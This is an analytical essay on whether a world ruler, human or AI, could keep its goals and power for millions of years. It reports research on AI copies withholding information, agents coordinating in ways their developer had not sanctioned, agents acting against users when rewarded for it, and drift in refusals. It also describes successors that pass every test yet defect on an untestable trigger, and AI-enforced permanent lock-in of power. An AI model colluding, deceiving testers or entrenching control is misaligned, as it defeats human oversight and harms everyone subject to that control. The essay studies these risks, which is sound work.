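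The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic reason to doubt that one mind could run an economy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, like a shipper's knowledge of which boats are leaving half empty. No planner could collect it all. Prices let people use such knowledge without passing it on. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why.

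An AI ruler could put a copy of itself in every port and let each copy decide what to load. It could also keep prices and markets, since a singleton has to be able to control the main features of its domain but doesn't have to plan every shipment. Hayek's objection is therefore stronger against central planning than against central rule. But a copy that makes its own decisions based on things the centre doesn't know is harder for the centre to check.

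Teams of AI agents already have a version of Hayek's problem. A single agent remembers everything it has done, but team members have to compress what they know into messages, which loses some of it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, giving both the same total computing power. On financial analysis that was easy to divide up, the best kind of team did 81% better than a single agent, but on planning tasks in which every step depended on the one before, the worst kind did 70% worse.

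Teams also magnified errors, about 17-fold when agents worked separately and about fourfold when a coordinator checked their work. These were models from 2025, and a ruler could give a team far more computing power than a single agent. Still, Kim and colleagues found that teams helped least where a single agent was already doing well, so more capable AI might gain less from being split into many agents.

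### Identical copies with different interests

Two copies of the same AI don't necessarily share a goal. If someone who wants to be rich were copied, each copy would want the money for itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise this problem in their Forethought essay for digital copies of human brains, which could conflict because each would pursue its own happiness.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested cooperation among copies of a model in a very simple game. Ten agents running on the same model had to complete tasks using pieces of information that other agents held. Agents lost nothing by sharing a piece, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. Groups of OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the possible total, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%.

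The researchers then automated half of the exchange to find out what had gone wrong. o3 reached 95% of the maximum when a program answered all requests for information, so it could play the game. It reached only 15% when the program made all the requests and o3 just had to answer them, because it withheld information from its own copies for no gain. Small bonuses for sharing helped the models that had this problem. A ruler could presumably train its copies to cooperate better than o3 did, but it could not assume that they would cooperate just because they were copies.

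METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many AI agents had coordinated in ways that their developer, OpenAI, had not sanctioned. A ruler could therefore have copies that cooperate with one another but are not loyal to the person or company they work for.

A human ruler might be worse off with AIs that stay united but don't keep their goals than with AIs that do neither. If copies of an AI reason alike, an argument that turns one of them against the ruler could turn them all. An AI that ruled for itself would have the same problem if some of its copies changed their goals but could still work together well.

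### Storing a goal

To keep copies loyal for a very long time, the ruler first needs a lasting record of what they should be loyal to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think written rules are not detailed enough for this. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a technology invented since. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was a digital copy of a founder's brain or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders. If the goal were to preserve democracy, for example, the stored mind could judge whether a million copies of one voter should have a million votes.

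Digital storage can keep such a mind intact almost indefinitely. Suppose each stored digit has a 1% chance of flipping before the next inspection. If the ruler keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance that the majority is wrong about a digit is about 3 in 10,000. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100,000. Modern error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less extra storage. The ruler can protect calculations in a similar way, by running each part several times on different machines and using the most common result.

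These methods assume that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a computer destroys everything on it at once. The ruler would therefore keep copies in many places and replace any that were lost. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy the record.

Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, so it won't stop an AI from adopting new goals if the program leads it to do so while running correctly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an AI's goals might be stored separately from its knowledge, in which case it could learn new facts without changing its goals. People's values, though, seem to be spread across countless habits and intuitions that change with experience. The meaning of a goal can also shift. An AI told to protect all citizens might learn that a citizen's identity is much less clear than its designers thought.

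### Starting again from the original

A ruler could prevent some of this drift by regularly resetting its copies to an earlier state. In Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's scheme, the institution would often reset copies doing routine work to a well-tested version. For a new dilemma, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original mind, tell it what it needed to know and ask for a decision.

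Experiments with current AI suggest that resets would help, because some drift comes from an agent's memory and deleting that memory would undo it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent write down lessons from programming problems over three rounds of work. The agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before this, but only 54.4% when it could consult its notes, although the underlying model had not changed. In another test, several models often acted against users' interests when they could see which actions had earned good feedback before, but never did so without such a record.

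It would also delete everything useful that the agent had learned, so the agent could never finish a long job such as building a power station. For such jobs, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that experienced copies work under less experienced ones, which might not understand every decision but could block anything catastrophic.

A fresh copy is also vulnerable, because somebody has to brief it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had AI models run a simulated investment fund. They instructed the models to maximise profit, while messages during the simulation urged them to cut emissions instead. Nearly all the recent models stuck to profit for 30 rounds. But when they took over from an older model that had given in to the pressure, and could read its record, many continued to deviate from the profit goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it.

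A judge that woke after five hundred years would depend even more on what its predecessors told it. If they had drifted, their summary of events might make the drift look reasonable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose waking several copies, giving each the facts in a different order and comparing their conclusions. Disagreement for no good reason would be a warning, but the comparison would not reveal a false statement that appeared in every version.

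### Eleven votes

The institution could also let many copies decide separately and follow the majority. If each of eleven copies has an independent 10% chance of getting a question wrong, the majority will be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000.

Even this risk of error adds up over many votes. If eleven copies voted once a year on something fundamental, the chance of at least one wrong result in a thousand years would be 26%. But adding copies takes few resources. With 21 copies, the chance of a wrong majority in a single vote falls to about one in 740,000, and the risk over a thousand years falls to 0.14%.

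Shared errors remove this protection. If all eleven copies have the same flaw and see the same evidence, they may all be wrong together, and the chance of a wrong decision is 10%, the same as for a single copy. Even if only 1% of questions mislead every copy, the majority will be wrong at least 1% of the time, however many copies vote.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this and shows that if the correlation between any two voters is γ, *n* voters are worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) finds that voting over repeated answers from a single model converges on the model's most common answer. If that answer is right on 85% of questions, the result of a million votes will also be right on 85%.

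Even different AI models make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected. Together, the nine models were equivalent to only about two independent voters and did no better than the best single model. Kohli treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, and people often disagree about such questions, so some of these errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. But copies of one AI would presumably have even more in common than models from different companies.

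Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose voting as a safeguard only against drift that is effectively random. Voting would fail against drift that spreads from one copy to another. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes how drift can spread when agents imitate a strategy that has brought others higher rewards.

The ruler could make errors less correlated by training its voters differently or giving them different experiences, but the voters might then also come to value different things. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that copies could end up in conflict if each kept its own understanding of a complicated goal. They prefer to have a central group interpret the goal and all other copies try to do what that group wants. This keeps the copies united, but an error in the central group reaches every copy, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would have several groups of interpreters settle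 their differences first.

### Building a better successor

All these methods rely on an AI that never becomes more capable than the original. A ruler might want a more capable AI to solve new problems or to keep ahead of AI that other people had built. It would then have to build a successor with the same goals, and that successor might later build its own.

Control loss accumulates over generations, as it does over levels of a hierarchy. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing on its goals intact, the goals have a 37% chance of surviving a hundred generations. With a 99.9% chance per generation, that rises to 90%.

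Keeping a copy of the original AI could break this chain. If Bartlett's eighteenth artist had seen the first drawing, they would probably have drawn an owl instead of a cat. Similarly, the original AI could examine its hundredth successor directly instead of relying on the ninety-ninth's judgement. But this would work only if the original could understand its successor, and successors are built to think of things the original can't.

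An AI that cared about its goals would try to pass them on, since a successor with other goals would not pursue them. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), formal models show that idealised agents can preserve their goals under certain conditions, but any guarantee has to be checked again once successors start choosing their own successors.

Proving that a successor is safe is difficult even in theory. An agent can't simulate a successor cleverer than itself, so it would need a general reason to trust the successor's judgement. It might demand a proof that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe. But a consistent system of logic of the usual kind can't prove this about itself. An agent that insisted on such a proof could approve only a successor that used a weaker logic than its own, and that successor could approve only one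 with a weaker logic still. Mathematicians have proposed ways around this obstacle, but none yet applies to anything like today's AI.

Testing can also miss a disloyal successor that behaves perfectly until it sees something its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody has yet factored. Such a successor would pass every test, however many the ruler ran. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising an AI closely whenever it meets something of this kind, and using tools that show what it is thinking. They also suggest making each successor only slightly more capable than its testers, who could make up the difference by working in large groups and taking more time.

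In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) doubts that anyone yet knows how to think clearly about where a long series of AIs building better AIs would lead. The later ones might understand the world in terms we can't follow. Asking for our approval would then be like asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey. Some researchers hope that AI can take over the work of keeping AI aligned with human goals. Conitzer replies that building such an AI would be the last alignment work people did, and they would have to get it right.

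An AI ruler that built an improved successor would take the same risk as a human ruler who let AI improve itself, so it might decide that the safest choice was not to build one.

A singleton would have an advantage here over a hegemon because it would have no rival to outpace it. It could spend a century examining one successor, or use an AI that was slow and expensive but easy to understand. A hegemon that waited so long might be overtaken.

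### Hanson's doubts

Robin Hanson made a more basic objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He argued that living forever doesn't mean keeping the same values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software can last indefinitely too, but people keep changing what it does, and it consistently "rots", or becomes harder to use and maintain. Hanson also doubts that an AI's values could be kept in a separate part that learning never changes.

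The comparison with organisations is only partly convincing. A nation's values change largely because its members die and others replace them, which needn't happen to an AI. Individual people also change, as Hanson says. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman attribute this to hunger and other bodily needs, ageing, pressure from others, and new information or arguments. Designers could build an AI without bodily needs or ageing, and perhaps reduce the pressure from others. But an AI needs new information to deal with a changing world.

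Software stops working mostly because the systems it depends on change. A game written for a 1985 computer won't run on a modern one, but the file is still intact, and an emulator that imitates the old machine can run it perfectly. A ruler that controlled the chip factories could keep making the computers its stored minds needed.

Hanson's point is stronger against a ruler that keeps updating itself. Programmers patch old software repeatedly, until nobody fully understands it. If each patch had a 0.1% chance of changing the ruler's goals in a way its tests missed, a thousand patches would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once. Notes on programming were enough to change what Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused to do, which also supports Hanson's doubts about separate values.

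### Choosing to stand still

An AI ruler that feared drift in its goals above all else could stop updating its views. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe several degrees of caution. The ruler could avoid only the arguments that had led some of its copies astray, using simple AI to recognise those arguments and keep them from the other copies. It could end all research in philosophy, so that even an incoherent set of values might survive because nobody examined it. At the extreme, it could halt technological and social change everywhere, so that it never faced a situation it had not considered in advance.

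Keeping the world unchanged is an extreme option, but it answers most of the objections so far well. A ruler in such a world would need no successors and few patches, and its copies would have little to learn. This is why Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years if stagnation were acceptable.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated how well information travels through an organisation over time and concluded that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even if nothing around it changes. Misunderstandings accumulate until those at the top know too little to find out what has gone wrong and repair it. But this conclusion is about people, who have no perfect record of how things stood before the trouble began. An AI ruler could shut down the confused part of its organisation and restart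 it from a stored copy.

A more serious problem for a stagnant ruler is a new development it can't prevent. Forethought gives the example of Japan, which was largely isolated for over two centuries and, according to the geographer Jared Diamond, had almost given up guns. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government hurried to rearm, and the regime fell fifteen years later. A world ruler would face no foreign fleets from Earth, but it might still run out of an essential mineral, find that its subjects had made a discovery in secret, or suffer from a design fault that only appeared after ten thousand years.

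Whether an AI ruler is safer if it stops learning depends on the risks of each choice. Suppose a ruler that keeps learning has a 0.1% chance each year of losing its goals, and one that stops learning has a 0.02% chance each year of meeting a problem it can't handle. The ruler that stops has an 82% chance of lasting a thousand years with its goals intact, compared with 37% for the other. But a ruler that keeps learning can also learn to reduce its risk, while the risk for one that stops stays at 0.02% a year, which gives it only a 14% chance of lasting ten thousand years.

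Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think technological progress alone is unlikely to change an AI's values, so a ruler could take a middle course, forbidding philosophy but continuing with engineering. Supervisors would approve each new design without studying it as deeply as the researchers had. But new technology raises new moral questions. Once a machine could copy a person, for example, the ruler would have to decide without philosophy whether the copy had the same rights.

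### Ruling without competitors

In a passage that Hanson quotes, MacAskill says that if one set of values dominated the world, "the absence of conflict and competition would remove one reason for change in values". Conquerors have imposed their religions and laws on the people they defeated, and states have copied more successful rivals, but a singleton would have no rivals to conquer it or to copy.

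Competition also ordinarily corrects leaders' mistakes. A company that believes its own false accounts goes bankrupt, and an army that believes its own false reports loses battles. Williamson began from Kenneth Boulding's remark that the leaders of large, authoritarian organisations are likely to live in "purely imaginary worlds".

In 1958 Chinese officials, under pressure to show that collective farming worked, reported a grain harvest of about 375 million tonnes when the real figure was about 200 million. The state took grain from the villages as if the reports were true, and tens of millions of people starved over the next few years, but the Communist Party stayed in power. A ruler with no serious challengers can be badly wrong about the world for a long time without losing control of it, even if its mistakes prevent it from achieving the goals it wanted control for.

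A lack of rivals could also let an AI ruler's goals drift. If a state with rivals comes to care less about its own strength, a stronger state may conquer it, so such changes tend not to last. Under a singleton they could last and accumulate, since no outsider would take advantage of them. After many small changes, the ruler might no longer care about staying in power and might let its control lapse.

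Without rivals to expose its mistakes, a singleton could try to find them itself. It could have separate groups of copies make competing forecasts and reward the most accurate, or reward some copies for finding errors in its reports. These groups would need enough independence to contradict the centre. If they also controlled factories or weapons, they could become rivals, so a cautious ruler would let them criticise it but not act. The ruler could then ignore their criticism, as governments often ignore their own inspectors.

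## How a short hold could become a permanent one

A new world government could make its power permanent in stages. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines one whose leaders can at first count on only ten years in power. They use those ten years to secure the next twenty, then those twenty to secure forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also expect stability to come in stages. A ruler could spread the effort over time, start before the best technology existed, and put off deciding exactly what to preserve. A group might begin by keeping the peace and settle on particular values only centuries later.

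MacAskill therefore thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone can build a permanent institution, and that escape velocity may even be within reach now. The American founders wrote a constitution that has kept some of their values alive for more than two centuries. If the United States built superintelligence first and had AGI enforce those values, the founders would have shaped the far future without having any of the technology that made their influence permanent.

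### Adding up the risks

A short hold on power can become permanent only if the risk of losing it falls fast enough. Suppose the first period lasts ten years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the ruler has a 10% chance of losing power in each. Twenty periods cover about 10 million years, and the ruler has a 12% chance of surviving them all. The yearly risk drops from about 1% in the first period to about one in 50 million in the twentieth, but the chance of survival keeps falling towards zero because the risk in each period is still 10%.

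If the risk per period also halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the chance of lasting forever is about 81%.

In general, if the risks in successive periods are *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)… As long as no single risk is 100%, this chance stays above zero if the sum of the risks is finite, and falls to zero if the sum is infinite. The halving risks add up to 0.2. If the *n*th risk is instead 10% divided by *n* (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the risks still shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the chance of surviving them all is zero.

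| Risk in each period | Chance of lasting 10 million years | Chance of lasting 88 trillion years | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 12% | 1% | 0% |
| 10% divided by *n* | 69% | 64% | 0% |
| Halves each time | 81% | 81% | 81% |

In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg says stars will last for perhaps 10 to 100 trillion years. A ruler in the middle row is certain to fall eventually but would probably outlast most of the stars. So in practice, the total risk over the first forty or so periods matters more than whether the sum is finite.

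### What could make the risks fall

Many past rulers also had ten secure years and tried to use them to secure more. Sandberg fitted curves to data on how long civilisations lasted and found that a constant risk of collapse fitted best, as Arbesman had found for empires. Sandberg says companies show a similar pattern after a dangerous start-up phase, except for a few very old and stable ones, such as Japanese hot-spring inns.

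If the yearly risk of falling is constant, a ruler is more likely to fall during a longer period. At the 0.45% yearly risk of Arbesman's ancient empires, a ruler would have a 4% chance of falling in the first ten years, 9% in the next twenty, and 30% in the fourth period, which lasts eighty years. To complete MacAskill's sequence, a ruler would therefore need something that past rulers lacked.

MacAskill suggests several reasons a short hold on power could become permanent. At technological maturity, when people have discovered all the major technologies, no new invention could upset the ruler's plans. Having no rivals would remove the risk of losing a war to one, and keeping copies of everything important in many places would let the ruler survive any local accident. He also expects superintelligent advisers to stop leaders from losing power by mistake. Much longer lives would give leaders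 a selfish reason to keep extending their rule.

But the period before technological maturity would be very dangerous. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that AGI could speed up the inventions and social changes that cause wars and shifts of power, so many of them might happen in a single year. If the first decade after AGI contained a century's worth of upheaval, a ruler who would otherwise have faced a 1% yearly risk of losing power would have a 37% chance of keeping it through the decade, instead of 90%. Extending a hold on power from ten years to twenty might be harder than any later extension.

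Maturity also wouldn't remove weapons already invented. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that destructive technology has always been more powerful than defensive technology, and predicts that this will remain true at the limits of what is possible. Copies don't protect against a flaw they all share.

People could try to interrupt such a sequence. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with an interim agreement. They started negotiating a permanent one after five years, and it took effect four years later. A ruler facing an expiry date would have to win consent again, but only if others still had the power to refuse.

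The same process could also serve a better purpose. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that a short period of reflection about the future could secure time for a longer one.

### Claiming the solar system

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. In his Forethought essay, Davidson argues that a country that used a temporary lead to claim the rest would control more than 99.9% of the solar system's resources. The country might then be able to claim everything beyond it too.

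Davidson doubts, though, that a leader could take so much. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries realised that letting it take more would leave them at its mercy. The leader might reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty. He leaves open whether going first would bring a large advantage.

The size of that advantage depends on how fast industry in space can copy itself. Two countries might each send up one small factory that builds more factories, with the leader starting four months earlier. When the free resources run out, the leader will have 56% of the factories if their number doubles every year, and 94% if it doubles every month. This assumes that the follower doesn't use those four months to shoot down the first factory.

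A leader could make a temporary lead permanent even if it claimed resources only in proportion to its share of world output. Suppose fast growth had given a country 90% of world output. Once it reached the limits of technology, others would normally catch up by copying it. But if it had meanwhile claimed 90% of the solar system, they could copy all its machines and still have only a ninth of its resources. The country would not necessarily be a singleton, however, because rivals with 10% of the Sun's output would have more than 100 million times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and might well be able to defend themselves.

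MacAskill suggests delaying such claims by treaty, perhaps with rules that take effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. He complains that governments don't discuss this seriously because they think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely within the next few decades. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist, worries more broadly that expansion into space will lead to wars between planets and totalitarian government. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, replies that federal institutions could reduce these risks, beginning with a stronger United Nations or a world space agency.

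### Attack and defence in space

Settling other stars could also make a division of power permanent. MacAskill argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles one first could keep it indefinitely. The long-term division of power would then depend on how star systems were first allocated, whether by auction, by agreement or by getting there first.

The most detailed argument for easy defence concerns whole galaxies. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), Beren Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. Each belongs to a civilisation that can use all of its galaxy's energy. The attacker has three kinds of weapon:

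- **Lasers** arrive without warning. But the attacker sees its targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It will miss anything that has changed course unpredictably in the meantime.
- **Missiles** travelling close to the speed of light can steer towards a moving target. But if the defender sees the launch of a missile travelling at 90% of the speed of light, it has over 250,000 years to prepare, and it only has to push the missile slightly off course.
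- **Invasion ships** have to slow down, which makes them visible for thousands of years. They then face an enemy with all its factories nearby.

Millidge concludes that a well-prepared defender would need far less energy than its attacker. A careless defender could still suffer terribly, because stars and planets move predictably and a laser could destroy whatever people had built around them.

Distance explains most of the defender's advantage, but the nearest star is only 4.2 light years away. A laser fired at it would rely on information about eight and a half years old by the time it hit, and a missile at 90% of the speed of light would give less than six months' warning. Millidge thinks attack and defence are "much more finely balanced" between neighbouring stars, with only a small advantage for the defender. Sandberg also thinks the balance depends on scale. In orbit around the Earth,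 lasers, missiles and debris threaten everyone, while defenders separated by the largest distances in the universe look very safe. MacAskill's argument is about individual star systems, where the case for easy defence is weakest.

If defence turned out to be easy, it would preserve whatever arrangement existed when settlement began. A world government that sent out the first ships could hold its territory against outsiders. But if the United States and China each sent ships, neither could conquer the other's stars afterwards, and no singleton could form unless they agreed to merge. Easy defence would also help rebels, because a colony that broke away would be as hard to conquer as any other territory. A singleton therefore needs to be able to retake its own colonies easily while remaining hard for outsiders to attack.

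The best defence against attack could make rebellion even harder to suppress. Millidge advises a galactic civilisation that fears attack to leave its stars and scatter its people among billions of habitats that change course at random. A ruler who followed this advice would find it very hard to locate and punish a rebellious habitat.

### Ruling across light years

Distance also delays orders and reports. If a colony at the nearest star rebelled, no response from Earth could arrive for about eight and a half years. If the colony's industry doubled every year, it would be about 360 times larger by then. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a ruler at one edge would learn of a rebellion at the other only after 100,000 years.

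Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes putting a superintelligent guard on every spacecraft to prevent crimes that a distant central government would struggle to punish afterwards. The guards would need to keep their goals without supervision, since any correction from the central government would arrive years or millennia late.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a civilisation could spread across many galaxies and keep its original values if every expedition started with stable goals. Colonies that met after a long separation could settle their differences by rules they had all carried since the beginning. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes one based on shared values, so such a civilisation could count as a singleton even though its parts could not communicate fast enough to act together.

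Small differences between colonies could grow, though. *Burning the cosmic commons* (Hanson, 1998) argues that if nothing can travel faster than light, a kind of natural selection may eventually determine how settlers at the frontier behave. Suppose most colonies wait 90 years before launching new ships, a few wait only 10, and every trip takes 10 years. After a thousand years, the slower settlers have made ten trips and the faster ones fifty, so the faster settlers hold the frontier, however few there were at first. To prevent this, a ruler would have to keep such differences from arising or send out its own fastest ships first.

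A ruler could instead forbid interstellar settlement. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects a strong world government to want either to ban interstellar colonies or to control them tightly, because independent colonies could undo its policies on matters such as population growth and changing values. He thinks controlling colonies would be very hard.

A ban might be hard to enforce too. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. A single ship would need a tiny fraction of that energy, and could carry an AGI and the robots to build a new civilisation. If the chance of a ship escaping were 1 in 10,000 each year, the chance of an escape within 10,000 years would be 63%.

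Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention that a ruler wanting only to outlive the Earth could compromise by settling just a few neighbouring stars, so that messages would take only a few years to arrive.

Even a few colonies would make the ruler more likely to survive somewhere but less likely to control everything. If each of ten colonies had an independent 1% chance of breaking away in any century, the ruler would have almost no chance of losing all ten in the same century. But it would have a 9.6% chance of losing at least one, which might grow into a rival.

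A hostile colony might also be able to destroy all the others. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists machines that copy themselves and hunt down civilisations, a hypothetical form of matter that converts ordinary matter on contact, and vacuum decay. If a million independent star systems each had a one in a billion chance a year of causing such a disaster, one would probably happen within 700 years. The essay calls for an effective system of government before anyone leaves for another star. Its argument assumes that the systems are independent, but loyal guards might prevent that. Its estimates of how likely each danger is to be real are guesses. Sandberg also notes that even vacuum decay could not reach everything, because the universe is expanding.

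### Natural disasters, aliens and the end of energy

No ruler could survive a constant outside risk forever, however well it managed its internal risks. Suppose the ruler whose risk halved each period also faced a one-in-a-million chance each year of a natural disaster that ended its rule, in line with Ord's estimate for humanity. Its chance of lasting 10 million years would fall from 81% to about one in 44,000.

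Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an AI civilisation could greatly reduce this risk. Biological diseases would not affect it, and it could probably detect and deflect asteroids. It could not stay on an unprotected Earth forever, but it would have many millions of years to move. The changing Sun will kill complex life on Earth in one to two billion years and is likely to swallow the planet in seven to eight billion.

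Aliens are harder to plan for because they could be as powerful as the ruler when they first meet. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson says that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would have to compete with expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here". Sandberg also thinks we might start noticing aliens in about a billion years. Each civilisation could keep its own territory if defence is easy, but otherwise nobody can say who would win.

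The danger from aliens would not last forever either. About 150 billion years from now, the expansion of the universe will have put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies out of reach. If a single institution controls those galaxies by then, no outsider can ever interfere with it. Going from one billion to 150 billion years takes only about seven doublings. An institution that faced a 10% risk from aliens in each doubling would have a 48% chance of getting through all seven.

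After the stars burn out, a civilisation could still get energy from black holes. Sandberg explains that matter spiralling into a fast-spinning black hole can release up to 40% of its mass as energy, far more than nuclear fusion does. But the supply of matter within reach is finite, so usable energy will eventually run out and end any ruler's control.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years. A society that lasted trillions of years would also need space travel and would have to cope with surprises in physics, since the universe is only 13 billion years old and people have studied it scientifically for only a few hundred years. Leaving aside the possibility of aliens, their best guess is still that a trillion years of stability is possible, and they think the arguments justify giving this a probability of at least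 20%.

If the risk of losing control were the same every year, a ruler would need a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 trillion to have an even chance of lasting a trillion years. It could not learn from experience alone that its risk was this low. After a million years without losing control, it could be 95% confident only that its yearly risk had been below about three in a million.
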